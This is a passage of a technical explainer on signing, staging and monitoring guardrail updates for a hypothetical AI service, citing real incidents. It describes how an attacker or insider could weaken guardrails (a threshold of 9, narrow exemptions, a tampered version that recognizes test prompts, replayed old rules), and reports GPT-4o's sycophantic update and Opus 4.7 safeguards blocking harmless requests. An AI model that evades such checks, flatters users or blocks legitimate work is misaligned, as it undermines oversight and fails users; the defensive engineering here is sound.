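3. It downloads the timestamp statement and checks the signature and expiry date. A lower version number than last time suggests a replay. The same number means that nothing has changed, and the server stops here. The statement must not point to an older snapshot either.
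4. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the hash and version number in the timestamp statement. It checks the signatures and expiry date, and makes sure that no targets list has disappeared or returned to an earlier version.
5. It downloads the targets list and checks it against the snapshot in the same way. If the analysts have their own delegated list, the server checks that too.
6. It downloads the blocklist, stopping at the size given in the targets list so that an attacker can't fill the disk with an endless file. If the hash matches, it passes the blocklist to the guardrail.

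If a check fails, the server discards the new file and reports the problem. The specification lets each company decide what happens next. For safety rules, the sensible choice is usually to fail stale, which here means to keep enforcing version 812. The version checks also prevent the service from undoing a bad blocklist by resending version 812, so it has to release the old contents as version 814.

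A server that has just started has no earlier version numbers to compare against. An attacker could give it an old package, and only the expiry dates would reveal that it was old. This matters for an AI service that adds servers whenever traffic rises. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has rules for one tool that forbid cleanup from deleting the trusted root list but treat stored timestamp and snapshot files as disposable. The invented service should also keep the latest version numbers and include them when it sets up a new server.

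### How many keys to require

The service can require signatures from several people's keys. The required number is a "threshold" in the specification, but "quorum" avoids confusion with a classifier's threshold.

Suppose the service has three keys and requires two signatures, so an attacker needs at least two keys. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two are stolen is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* = 0.01. This is 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

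A quorum also affects how often the service can sign at all. The last column assumes that each key holder is unavailable 10% of the time:

| Signatures required | Yearly chance that a thief can sign | Share of the time when the service can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Samuel and colleagues consider requiring signatures from two of two keys enough to give a small project some protection. But losing either key would then stop updates until the root role replaced it, so requiring two of three is a better choice for a service that changes rules every day.

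These theft figures are too optimistic if one event can expose several keys. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organization with many keys will probably store some of them together, which makes them no safer than a single key. Three people may also use the same password manager, or generate their keys with the same faulty software. At the invented service, they might all review packages on one internal web page. An attacker who controlled that page could show them a harmless blocklist and get them to sign a different one.

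Even a small risk shared by all three keys can outweigh the risk of separate thefts. Suppose each key still has a 1% yearly chance of theft, but 0.2 percentage points of that come from an event that exposes all three. The yearly chance that a thief gets at least two keys is then about 0.22%, roughly seven times the earlier figure.

A thief can also collect keys one at a time. If the service uses the same three keys for five years, the chance that a thief gets at least two of them is about 0.7%, assuming independent thefts. Replacing all three every year reduces that chance to about 0.15%, because a key stolen in one year is useless in the next.

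The holders should therefore keep their keys on separate devices with different passwords, and each should check the package's hash on their own machine before signing. Samuel and colleagues also recommend using different types of keys and different software to generate them.

### Signing prompts, policies and classifiers

The service should sign everything that can change what its guardrails do, including system prompts, policy text, thresholds, classifier weights and combining logic. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could pair a new classifier with the old classifier's threshold, and both signatures would be valid.

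*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list of hashes that covers all of a model's files. A program can calculate the hashes in parallel and split a very large file into portions. The invented service's list should also name the version of the main model, because the test results apply only to that version.

CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between training and publication. The training job could sign a classifier's weights as soon as it finishes, and the people who approve the release could sign the complete package later.

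Servers should check the signature after downloading a package and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes to files on the server's disk. It would be especially useful for system prompts stored in a database, as in McKinsey's Lilli. If the assistant checked the signature each time it loaded the prompt, an intruder with write access could delete or damage the prompt but not replace it with one of their own. The intruder could still put back an old signed prompt, unless the assistant also checked the version number.

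The program should read the file once, then check and use those same bytes. If it checks the file and then opens it again, an attacker can replace the file in between. Checking a system prompt takes almost no time. Checking a 10-gigabyte classifier would take about ten seconds at one gigabyte per second, but the server would do this only when it loads the classifier.

An attacker who controls the whole server can remove the check or change the rules in memory after the check runs. They could also add their own public key, much as the earlier eScan attackers added their certificate to Windows. Checking at load time therefore helps mainly against someone who can write to the rule files but not to the screening program or its keys.

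### Recording how a package was made

A signature can cover a statement about a file as well as the file itself. A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a file's contents, about how it was produced and about its properties, such as a test score.

At the invented service, the build system could sign a statement that it built package 813 from a particular version of the official repository. The test system could sign another that the package flagged none of 30,000 harmless prompts. The servers would accept only packages with both statements, so nobody could skip the tests by sending a package directly.

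A build attestation might have exposed the malicious LiteLLM release, because the code came from a lookalike repository. But this would have worked only if the attestation recorded the true source and users' software required the official repository. An attacker who controls the build system can also make it sign a false attestation. The build and test systems should therefore use separate keys and administrators.

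### Current signing tools

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing AI models. The format puts the hashes of all the files in one signed list, which is stored separately so the files don't change. The list can include configuration files and datasets, and a company could use the same approach for prompts and policies. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the software for creating and checking these signatures, and *model-signing 1.1.1* is a later release.

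Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, tried the format. In September 2025, CoSAI still listed signed statements about how a model was made as a planned feature, so a company that wanted them needed another tool.

Companies can use the format with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate naming the account, so there is no long-lived private key to steal. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log. The person checking the file has to specify which account should have signed it, because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature. In the Kaggle prototype, the site signed models automatically when users uploaded them, so anyone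 who took over a user's account could presumably have obtained a signature by uploading a model.

For rules rather than models, a company could use Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that decides whether to allow a request according to written policies. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* explains how the program loads new policies without a restart. If signature checking is on, the program checks the signature on the list of files, makes sure no file is missing or extra, and compares each file's hash. If any check fails, it keeps the old policies and reports an error.

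Open Policy Agent's signature checking provides less protection than The Update Framework. It supports only one signature per package and ignores the date of signing, so an old package with a valid signature would pass. It accepts unsigned packages unless signature checking is turned on, and some of its commands, mainly for testing, don't check signatures. A company can write its own checking code as an extension, which could require two signatures and a higher version number.

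ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, kept using the MD5 hash function in the signatures on its databases of detection rules long after researchers had learned how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. This weakness is not easy to exploit, because an attacker would have to get ClamAV's staff to sign one of the two files before substituting the other.

Version 1.5.0 of ClamAV (2025) introduced separate signature files that don't depend on MD5. If one of these files is missing, the program falls back to the old check, so an attacker who can block the file can force the program to use the weaker method. An optional setting prevents this by disabling MD5 for signatures. A company that changes its signing method should set a date after which its servers stop accepting the old one.

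### How long a signature should last

An attacker who can't forge updates can still withhold new ones by resending old, correctly signed files to the servers. The timestamp statement limits this because it soon expires, and only the holder of the timestamp key can renew it. But the statement also expires if the company's signing machine breaks down, and the servers then refuse all new updates until the machine is working again.

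Suppose the service renews the statement every 10 minutes and each statement lasts an hour. Servers will notice withheld updates within an hour, and the signing machine can be down for up to 50 minutes without causing trouble. If each statement lasted 24 hours, the machine could be down for almost a day, but an attacker could also withhold updates for a day without raising an alarm. If the withheld update were the maintenance-mode rule, about 300 harmful requests would get through in a day, compared with 13 in an hour.

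A second signing machine with its own timestamp key would let the service keep the short lifetime. If either key is enough to sign a timestamp, the yearly chance that a thief gets one rises from 1% to about 2%. The added risk is reasonable, because a timestamp key alone only lets the thief withhold updates until the snapshot, targets or root list expires.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that the targets and snapshot lists should last about as long as the usual interval between changes. The root list can last for several years, so its keyholders don't have to take out their keys often. Servers also need a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set a server's clock back can make expired files look valid.

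After a signing outage, the hypothetical service's guardrails would keep enforcing their last good rules. A stricter design would block all requests once the rules expired, but then a broken signing machine would shut down the whole assistant.

### AI chips whose rules need several signatures

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using quorums to control AI chips that belong to other people. A security system inside a chip could enforce rules about the chip's use, such as a limit on the amount of computation in a training run. The rules would need to change as AI develops, but neither the owner nor any one government should be able to rewrite them alone.

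*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program for checking an update's signatures. The chip calculates the hash of the new rules, ignores signatures from unknown parties, counts each known party once and accepts the update when it has enough valid signatures. Changing one number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change who may sign future updates.

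The owner of a chip may prefer the old rules and not install an update. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip need a new license at regular intervals to keep working. Each license would name the oldest version of the rules that the chip may still use. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could ignore new rules for up to three months.

The expiry problem is more serious when updates need more than one signer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty under which several major states must all sign each update, and chips lock down when the current one expires. Any one state could then threaten to disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips would have even more reason to do so.

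The proposed solution is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them. But if the group is too small, its members could secretly extend the old rules for their own data centers after publicly agreeing to stricter ones. With only three states, a majority of two could still pressure the third by refusing an extension. Chips could instead revert to a basic set of restrictive rules, but according to the report, this would be very hard to build into early versions.

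These chips are still a research proposal. Petrie and Aarne outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. They note that physical attacks can defeat signature checks on some existing devices. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check can make the chip accept a false file.

The invented service owns its servers and wants them up to date, so it does not need licenses. But it could copy the separate quorum for extensions. If a targets list was about to expire while most key holders were away, one on-call engineer could extend it for a day but could not change any rule. The standard version of The Update Framework has no such role, so the service would have to add it to the servers' checks.

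### What a valid signature does not prove

A signature proves that someone used a particular key to approve exactly these bytes. If two analysts sign a package that sets the threshold to 9 instead of 0.9, every server will accept it and stop flagging requests. CrowdStrike's faulty rules in July 2024 came from CrowdStrike itself, so a signature check would not have stopped them.

A signature also does not show that the author was honest or that the second signer read the change. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal procedures are secure and do not cover them in their design. An insider who persuades a colleague to approve a harmful exemption gets the same valid signatures as an honest analyst. CoSAI similarly notes that a signature does not establish a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on its training and data.

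Signatures make it easier to deal with a dishonest author afterward. CoSAI recommends tying each claim to the identity of whoever made it, so others can stop trusting that person if the claim turns out to be false. If an analyst at the invented service signs a harmful exemption, the service can revoke the analyst's key and re-examine every other change the analyst signed.

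## Releasing a change in stages

A signed package can still contain a faulty rule that every test missed, and all of the invented service's servers would load it within minutes. To limit the damage, the service can first use the new version for only a small part of its traffic. CrowdStrike did not release its faulty July 2024 update in stages.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the service only records the new rule's verdicts on real traffic, and the old rule still determines what happens to users' requests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting in shadow mode for most AI systems that control safety-critical networks, and letting a new version act on some of the traffic only after engineers have bounded the risk.

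Shadow mode resembles replay, but it uses current requests, including attacks that began only hours earlier. It also runs on the live servers, so engineers can see whether the new rule slows the servers at busy times.

Both versions judge the same requests, so small differences are easy to find. Suppose the old classifier flags 500 of 100,000 requests and the new one flags 510. If those numbers came from two separate groups of users, the difference could easily be chance. In shadow mode, staff can read the exact requests on which the versions disagree.

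Anthropic has used shadow mode to measure a new set of safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one. At the invented service, those rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 flags a day. The 0.38% comes from an earlier paper, so the two systems may not have judged the same traffic. A low flag rate also doesn't show that a classifier catches attacks. To test that, Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system.

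Running a second classifier on every request can be expensive. Uber uses only a sample of its traffic, according to Pal and colleagues.

### From 1% of users to everyone

In a staged rollout, the service starts enforcing the new version for a small share of users and moves on to larger shares if the measurements stay normal. The invented service could release a new classifier like this:

| Stage | Requests a day that depend on the new version | Shortest stay | Condition for moving on |
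|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | None | 1 day | The changed verdicts match the forecast, and a reviewer has read a sample of them |
| 1% of users | 100,000 | 1 day | Fewer than 0.1% of requests end in an error, the flag rate matches the forecast, and the new version blocks known attacks as often as the old one |
| 10% of users | 1 million | 1 day | The same, and the flag rate is also normal for each major language and large customer |
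| Everyone | 10 million | No limit | The service keeps measuring and has the old version ready |

The service's operators should write down the conditions for stopping a rollout before it starts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends fixed stopping criteria for AI features that influence what users do. Otherwise, an engineer who has spent three weeks on a classifier may find a reason to ignore a bad result.

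Software can then check the conditions and stop the rollout on its own. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes this process at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Each engineering team chooses measurements for its own service, such as keeping internal errors below 0.1% of responses. If the measurements get worse where new code is running, the release system restores the old code, often before anyone knows which service has failed.

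Cloudflare also tests the release system on data from past incidents to see how quickly it would have reacted. The invented service could do the same with the flag rates from its own past mistakes.

### Cisco's guardrail platform

Cisco never changes a version of its guardrails after building it, according to a description of the platform by Swanda and colleagues in September 2025. To change anything, engineers build a new version and install it next to the current one, and a router sends each customer's requests to the right version. At least two versions are usually in production, one that enforces its verdicts and one in shadow mode. If a new version causes trouble, Cisco can send customers back to the old one, which is still running.

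This also separates routine engineering from the slow work of checking verdicts. Engineers can install a fix in production immediately, because no customer depends on the new version yet. The platform stores classifier scores, which stay valid as long as the classifier doesn't change. When only a detection rule has changed, the platform can reuse those scores to retest the whole guardrail quickly and with little compute.

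A detection rule goes through three environments on a fast release route. In the first, staff check how the rule changes the verdicts on stored prompts. In the second, the complete guardrail, including the new rule, scans a large collection of prompts. The third is production, where the rule reaches customers gradually. Shadow mode is optional on this route.

Cisco takes several days to weeks to release new models and combining logic. Engineers first compare the new version with the current one on selected prompts, outside production. Threat analysts and the model's owners review the differences, and staff update the detection rules to correct systematic mistakes. The new version then runs in shadow mode in production. Cisco analyzes the results and decides whether to gradually move customers to the new version based on changes in the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the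 flag rate.

When Cisco can't see a customer's prompts, it looks for a higher flag rate on synthetic or previously captured prompts, which may not resemble what that customer's users write.

Swanda and colleagues don't give the sizes of the stages, the limits for each measurement, or how many faults the stages caught. Their paper is therefore better evidence that such a platform is practical than that it prevents outages. Separate versions also don't protect the parts they share, so a faulty change to the router could still affect every customer.

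### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

In 2025, Cloudflare released its software in stages, starting with its employees and then free customers. But it sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, and two of those changes caused large outages.

The first came on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare uses a machine learning classifier to tell bots from human visitors. The classifier depends on a file listing its features, the properties of a request that it considers. According to Cloudflare (2025), its systems produced a new file every few minutes and sent it to the whole network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

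That day, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries in the file. The software that read it accepted at most 200 features, which had seemed generous because the classifier used only about 60. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also blocked people.

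Engineers initially suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. The failures came and went because Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, and the file was faulty only when it came from a part that had already been changed. The company had staged the change to the database but not the release of the file that the database produced. It later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

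The second outage, on December 5, began with Cloudflare's effort to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own programs on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0, TechInformed reports. In response, Cloudflare began raising the limit on how much of each request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released this change in stages.

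During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support the new limit. Cloudflare used this tool to evaluate new firewall rules before releasing them, much as a company would use shadow mode. The engineers didn't need it at the time, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which didn't release changes in stages. According to Cloudflare (2025), this triggered an error that had been in the code for years. Engineers had never used the off switch on a rule of that type before.

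The affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, returned errors for nearly every request. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but the outage lasted 25 minutes.

At the invented service, a fault that made 28% of requests fail for 25 minutes would cause about 49,000 requests to fail under full release and about 490 at the 1% stage. The fault would also be obvious almost immediately at the 1% stage, because about 19 of the group's 69 requests a minute would fail.

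After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes in stages, but it had not finished doing so before the second outage in December. The second outage also shows that people can misjudge which changes are harmless, since everyone involved had reason to think that switching off an internal tool would not affect customers.

### The repair program and the outage it caused

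On May 1, 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished a repair program called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It had published the plan on December 19, two weeks after the second outage, and had meant to finish by the end of March.

The main addition is a system called Snapstone, which bundles configuration changes into packages and releases them gradually. It monitors the network during the release and restores the old configuration if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Before Snapstone, each team had to do a lot of work to stage its own configuration changes, and many didn't.

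Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has a copy that handles only free customers, who get each update first. In one week, the company started more than 50 releases of Workers this way, sometimes beginning one before the previous one had finished.

Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system stopped it. This is plausible because the faulty file caused crashes as soon as servers loaded it. But the prediction is Cloudflare's own, and the company says only that its configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases".

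The program itself caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells the rest of the internet how to reach them. Cloudflare wanted an automated task to replace the risky work of removing unwanted blocks by hand. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), the task was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but because of a mistake in the request, it received a list of all the blocks and started deleting them.

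It deleted blocks one after another, so an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or a quarter. Full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the deletions began. (Cloudflare gives the total as six hours and seven minutes, which doesn't match its own timeline.)

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Tuber and Trumic say most customers were spared because the deletion was gradual. But nothing measured the effect and stopped the task automatically, so the damage grew until a person intervened. Cloudflare planned to add an automatic stop for changes that spread too fast or too widely. Its tests had covered a customer removing a block, but not a program removing one without a customer's request.

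### How long a small fault takes to show

All three faults made websites unreachable. A classifier that flags slightly too many requests is much harder to notice, and the time it takes to detect the problem determines how long each stage should last.

Suppose a new version raises the invented service's flag rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. The service compares a group of users on the new version with an equally large group on the old one. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are really the same (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of requests needed in each group is approximately:

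*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.005 and *p*₂ = 0.007, *n* is about 23,400. At the 1% stage, the new version receives about 4,170 requests an hour, so it reaches *n* in 5.6 hours. In that time it flags about 47 more requests than the old version would have, compared with about 4,700 more under full release.

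Smaller rises take much longer to detect:

| New flag rate | Requests needed in each group | Time at 1% | Time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4,700 | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 0.7% | 23,400 | 5.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 0.6% | 85,800 | 21 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 0.51% | 7.9 million | 79 days | 7.9 days |

A day at 1% is therefore enough to detect a rise to 0.6%. The last row shows the service's limit for a small tightening, which is 1,000 extra flags a day. Staged groups can't check that limit, but shadow mode and replay can, because they compare both versions on the same requests.

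If everyone received the new version at once, 23,400 requests would arrive in under four minutes, so an alert service might detect the rise before the new version had flagged many more than 47 extra requests. But no users would be left on the old version for comparison, and because the flag rate varies through the day, engineers could mistake a real fault for the usual evening rise. If undoing the change took 25 minutes, as in Cloudflare's December outage, the new version would flag about 350 extra requests.

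The service should assign whole users to a group so that nobody gets different rules from one message to the next. However, the formula also assumes that requests are independent, and requests from the same user may not be. For example, a user who writes about poisons all day may trigger many flags. If each user sends ten requests and the correlation between verdicts on the same user's requests is 0.1, the service needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many requests. Detecting a rise to 0.7% would then take 10.7 hours.

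With 60 changes a day, a 5% false alarm rate would stop three harmless changes daily. Lowering the rate to 1% would raise the number of requests needed to test each change to about 34,800, which would take 8.4 hours. Checking the results five times during a stage and stopping at the first significant one raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Engineers should decide in advance when to check, or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

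A stopped rollout can delay other work. Cloudflare, which configures thousands of servers with a tool called Salt, notes that each halt blocks other configuration changes. The invented service could reduce such delays by combining its small changes into a few releases a day, but it would then have to find out which change in a release caused an alarm.

### Attacks that the first group rarely sees

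Staging is much better at revealing excess blocking than lost protection, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is a particular kind of dangerous attack, the service receives 100 of them a day, and the 1% group sends one on average. In a 5.6-hour stage, the group has a 79% chance of sending none. A new classifier could have lost all protection against this attack and still pass every condition based on ordinary traffic.

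A complete failure would be easier to notice than a narrow exemption. The 1% group normally produces about 21 flags an hour, so if someone set the threshold to 9 and the flags stopped, even 15 minutes without one would be suspicious. But an insider's exemption for a phrase that appears in 20 harmful requests a day would affect the 1% group only once every five days on average.

The service should therefore have its own software send known attacks, called test prompts, to both versions through the live system. About 200 test prompts per version are enough to detect a fall in the share blocked from 90% to 80%, with the same significance and power as before. Waiting for 200 real attacks in the 1% group would take more than six months.

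Replay has already run many of the same attacks on a test machine. Sending them to the live servers shows whether the version there behaves as it did in the test when it runs with the real configuration and main model. The prompts should come from accounts that look ordinary, so a tampered version can't recognize them and block only those. If an attack gets through, the software should record the miss and delete the answer.

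The flag rate must exclude planted prompts. If 200 of the 23,400 requests in the comparison were planted and the guardrail blocked 90% of them, the measured flag rate would rise by about 0.8 percentage points and hide the change that the comparison was meant to detect.

### Choosing the first group

Releasing a change to a small group first exposes a fault only if the fault affects that group. Cloudflare's December fault affected only websites that used both an older version of its software and a set of firewall rules called the Managed Ruleset. A first group without such websites would have shown no errors.

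Releasing a change to free customers first, as Cloudflare does, might not reveal a fault that depends on rules only paying customers use. Customers on the free plan have a separate Free Managed Ruleset, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). Employees are an even less typical group, but they are useful for finding crashes because they can report problems directly.

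The invented service should choose most of its first group at random from all users. It can hash each user's account number together with the release name and pick the accounts whose hashes fall in the lowest 1%. Each user then stays in the same group throughout one rollout, but different people go first in the next. If the same users always went first, they would have to put up with most of the service's mistakes.

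Random choice can still miss rare setups. If 50 business customers have added their own instructions to the system prompt, there is a 61% chance that a random 1% of customers includes none of them. The service should add a few customers with each important setup, preferably ones that have agreed to get updates early. The group should also include every version of the screening program still in use.

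For common languages, a random group is enough to reveal large faults. The 1% group sends about 1,000 requests a day in Swahili. If the flag rate for Swahili jumped from 0.5% to 5%, the service could detect the change with about 200 requests, which take roughly five hours to arrive. A full day gives a fairer sample, though, because a stage that runs from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. in California covers only the evening and the first hours of the night in East Africa.

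### Protecting everyone else in the meantime

A staged rollout delays protection for most users, which is a serious objection when an attack is already spreading. Suppose the analyst's detection rule for the maintenance-mode paragraph would block 300 harmful requests a day. If it spent a day in shadow mode, a day at 1% and a day at 10%, about 870 harmful requests would get through over those three days.

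The delay in stopping determined attackers is also longer than the percentages suggest, because a new rule offers little protection against them until it reaches everyone. Someone who gets blocked in the 1% group can open another account, which will probably still have the old rules. They can also compare the two accounts to work out what the new rule blocks before most users have it.

But a detection rule doesn't need three days. Replay has already counted the requests the rule matches, so the main remaining danger is an obvious failure on the live servers, such as a crash or a pattern that matches everything. Ten minutes at 1% and ten at 10% would reveal either, and would let through only about four of the harmful requests. A rule that matched everything would block about 690 requests in its first ten minutes instead of 69,000. This short release is worthwhile for nearly any detection rule,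 and Cisco's fast route is based on similar reasoning.

Some updates arrive too often for even these stages. Cloudflare's bot classifier received a new file every few minutes, so dozens of newer files would have replaced the one under test by the end of a 5.6-hour stage. A company with such a system can try each file on a few servers for a minute and check only for errors. That check would probably have caught the faulty file in November.

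The change that caused Cloudflare's December outage was part of an urgent response to a flaw in React, but it only switched off a testing tool. Cloudflare could have released it over an hour without leaving customers less protected. Companies should therefore ask whether the change itself is urgent, even when it belongs to an urgent project. Services also need an emergency release process for changes that can't wait 20 minutes.

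When a change loosens a rule, the objection doesn't apply, because the users who wait keep the stricter protection. They may get unnecessary refusals for another day or two, but if the change is a mistake, only the first group will have received harmful answers.

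## Detecting a bad change and undoing it

Some faults go undetected through every stage of a release. A new classifier may make mistakes on a subject people write about only in tax season, or with a setup that nobody in the first group used. The hypothetical service therefore has to keep measuring after everyone has the new version, and it needs a reliable way to restore the previous version under pressure.

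### What to watch after release

The service can leave most of its rollout measurements running permanently. Each one misses some faults that another would reveal:

| Measurement | A fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate by topic, language and customer | A blocklist entry that stops most German messages | A narrow exemption |
| Errors | A package that crashes the guardrail | Wrong verdicts that cause no error |
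| Delay | A pattern that takes seconds to check a long message | Faults in rules that run quickly |
| Share of test prompts blocked | A threshold of 9 instead of 0.9 | Attacks that staff haven't thought of |
| Appeals, in which users ask staff to reconsider a block | Harmless requests that no test covered | Harmful requests that got through |

Splitting the flag rate by topic and language makes small faults visible but also produces false alarms. With 50 topics and 40 languages, the service would check 90 rates every hour, or 2,160 a day. If every rate outside the range that covers 95% of normal results set off an alarm, staff would get about 108 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would reduce that to about one a week, if the counts varied only by chance. Real traffic varies more than that, so the software should compare each rate with the rate at the same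 hour in previous weeks.

Test prompts can quickly expose a complete loss of protection. Suppose the service sends 200 known attacks an hour, one every 18 seconds, and normally blocks 90% of them. If someone disabled the guardrail by setting the threshold to 9, five attacks in a row would get through within 90 seconds. A working guardrail would let through all five attacks in any given run about once in 100,000 times.

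Staff should also read a random sample of flagged requests. Reading a hundred a day would take about half an hour, and the result doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

### Why complaints come late

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, with new safeguards that block requests suggesting high-risk cybersecurity work. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Register, Claude Code users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub that month about blocks on seemingly harmless content, including prompts in Russian and cybersecurity teaching material.

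Some people complained as soon as they tried the model, but often to a company that didn't control the filter. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, received many such complaints. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user reported a block on the message "hello!" in a project for scheduling assembly-line work. A Cursor employee explained that the filter looks at the whole conversation and the project's code, so it can block a harmless message. Other users suspected a fault in Cursor. One decided that the filter had been right, because the project could have looked like an attempt to bias a system.

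In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor's staff reported "a lot of false positives on legit code". They suggested switching to another model and offered to tell Anthropic the type of project as evidence of a false positive. Users who switched had little reason to send more reports.

The error message could have offered a faster way to report mistaken blocks. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on a request about configuration options for Git, the version control program. The message linked to a form, but it was for requesting an adjustment based on how the person uses Claude. A button for reporting a mistaken block would have taken less effort to use and let Anthropic count the reports.

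Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it wanted to try the safeguards on a less capable model and learn from real use before releasing its more powerful Mythos models broadly. It also invited security professionals to apply to a verification program. The announcement included no forecast of how many harmless requests the safeguards would block, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaints resulted from a fault or from the strictness Anthropic intended.

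A bad rule can add too few complaints to notice quickly. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged requests at the invented service leads to a complaint, so the service gets about 50 complaints a day. A new rule that wrongly blocks 2,000 requests a day on one subject would add only two more, while the daily number varies by about seven through chance alone. It would take about 50 days for the extra complaints to add up to twice the normal variation in the total, and by then the rule would have blocked 100,000 harmless requests. If the subject normally produces five flags an hour, a chart of flags for that subject would show a jump to nearly 90 within the first hour.

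Several faults at once are even harder to recognize. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from March and April 2026 that made its coding assistant worse. None was a safety rule. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It reversed the first change, which reduced how long the model reasons by default, 34 days after making it.

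Complaints are still useful for finding out what is wrong. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find and fix these problems. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers objected that a new restriction did not exempt work commissioned by a client, which a chart of flag rates would not have shown.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

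In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to the model behind ChatGPT, even though the update had done well in OpenAI's measurements. The update was not to a filter, but OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it decided to release the update and how it undid it.

The new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

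| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model's behavior was not acceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours |

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The other tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it based on that result, a decision the company later called wrong.

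The trial relied on measurements such as thumbs-up ratings, which flattery can improve. A longer trial with the same measurements might only have made OpenAI more confident. Users' ratings may also have been part of the cause of the problem, because OpenAI had started training the model on them, and they can favor agreeable answers.

Good numbers can mislead the owners of a safety filter in the same way, since a filter that misses more attacks also draws fewer complaints. The service should therefore let a reviewer's specific doubt stop a release even if the numbers are good. After the withdrawal, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

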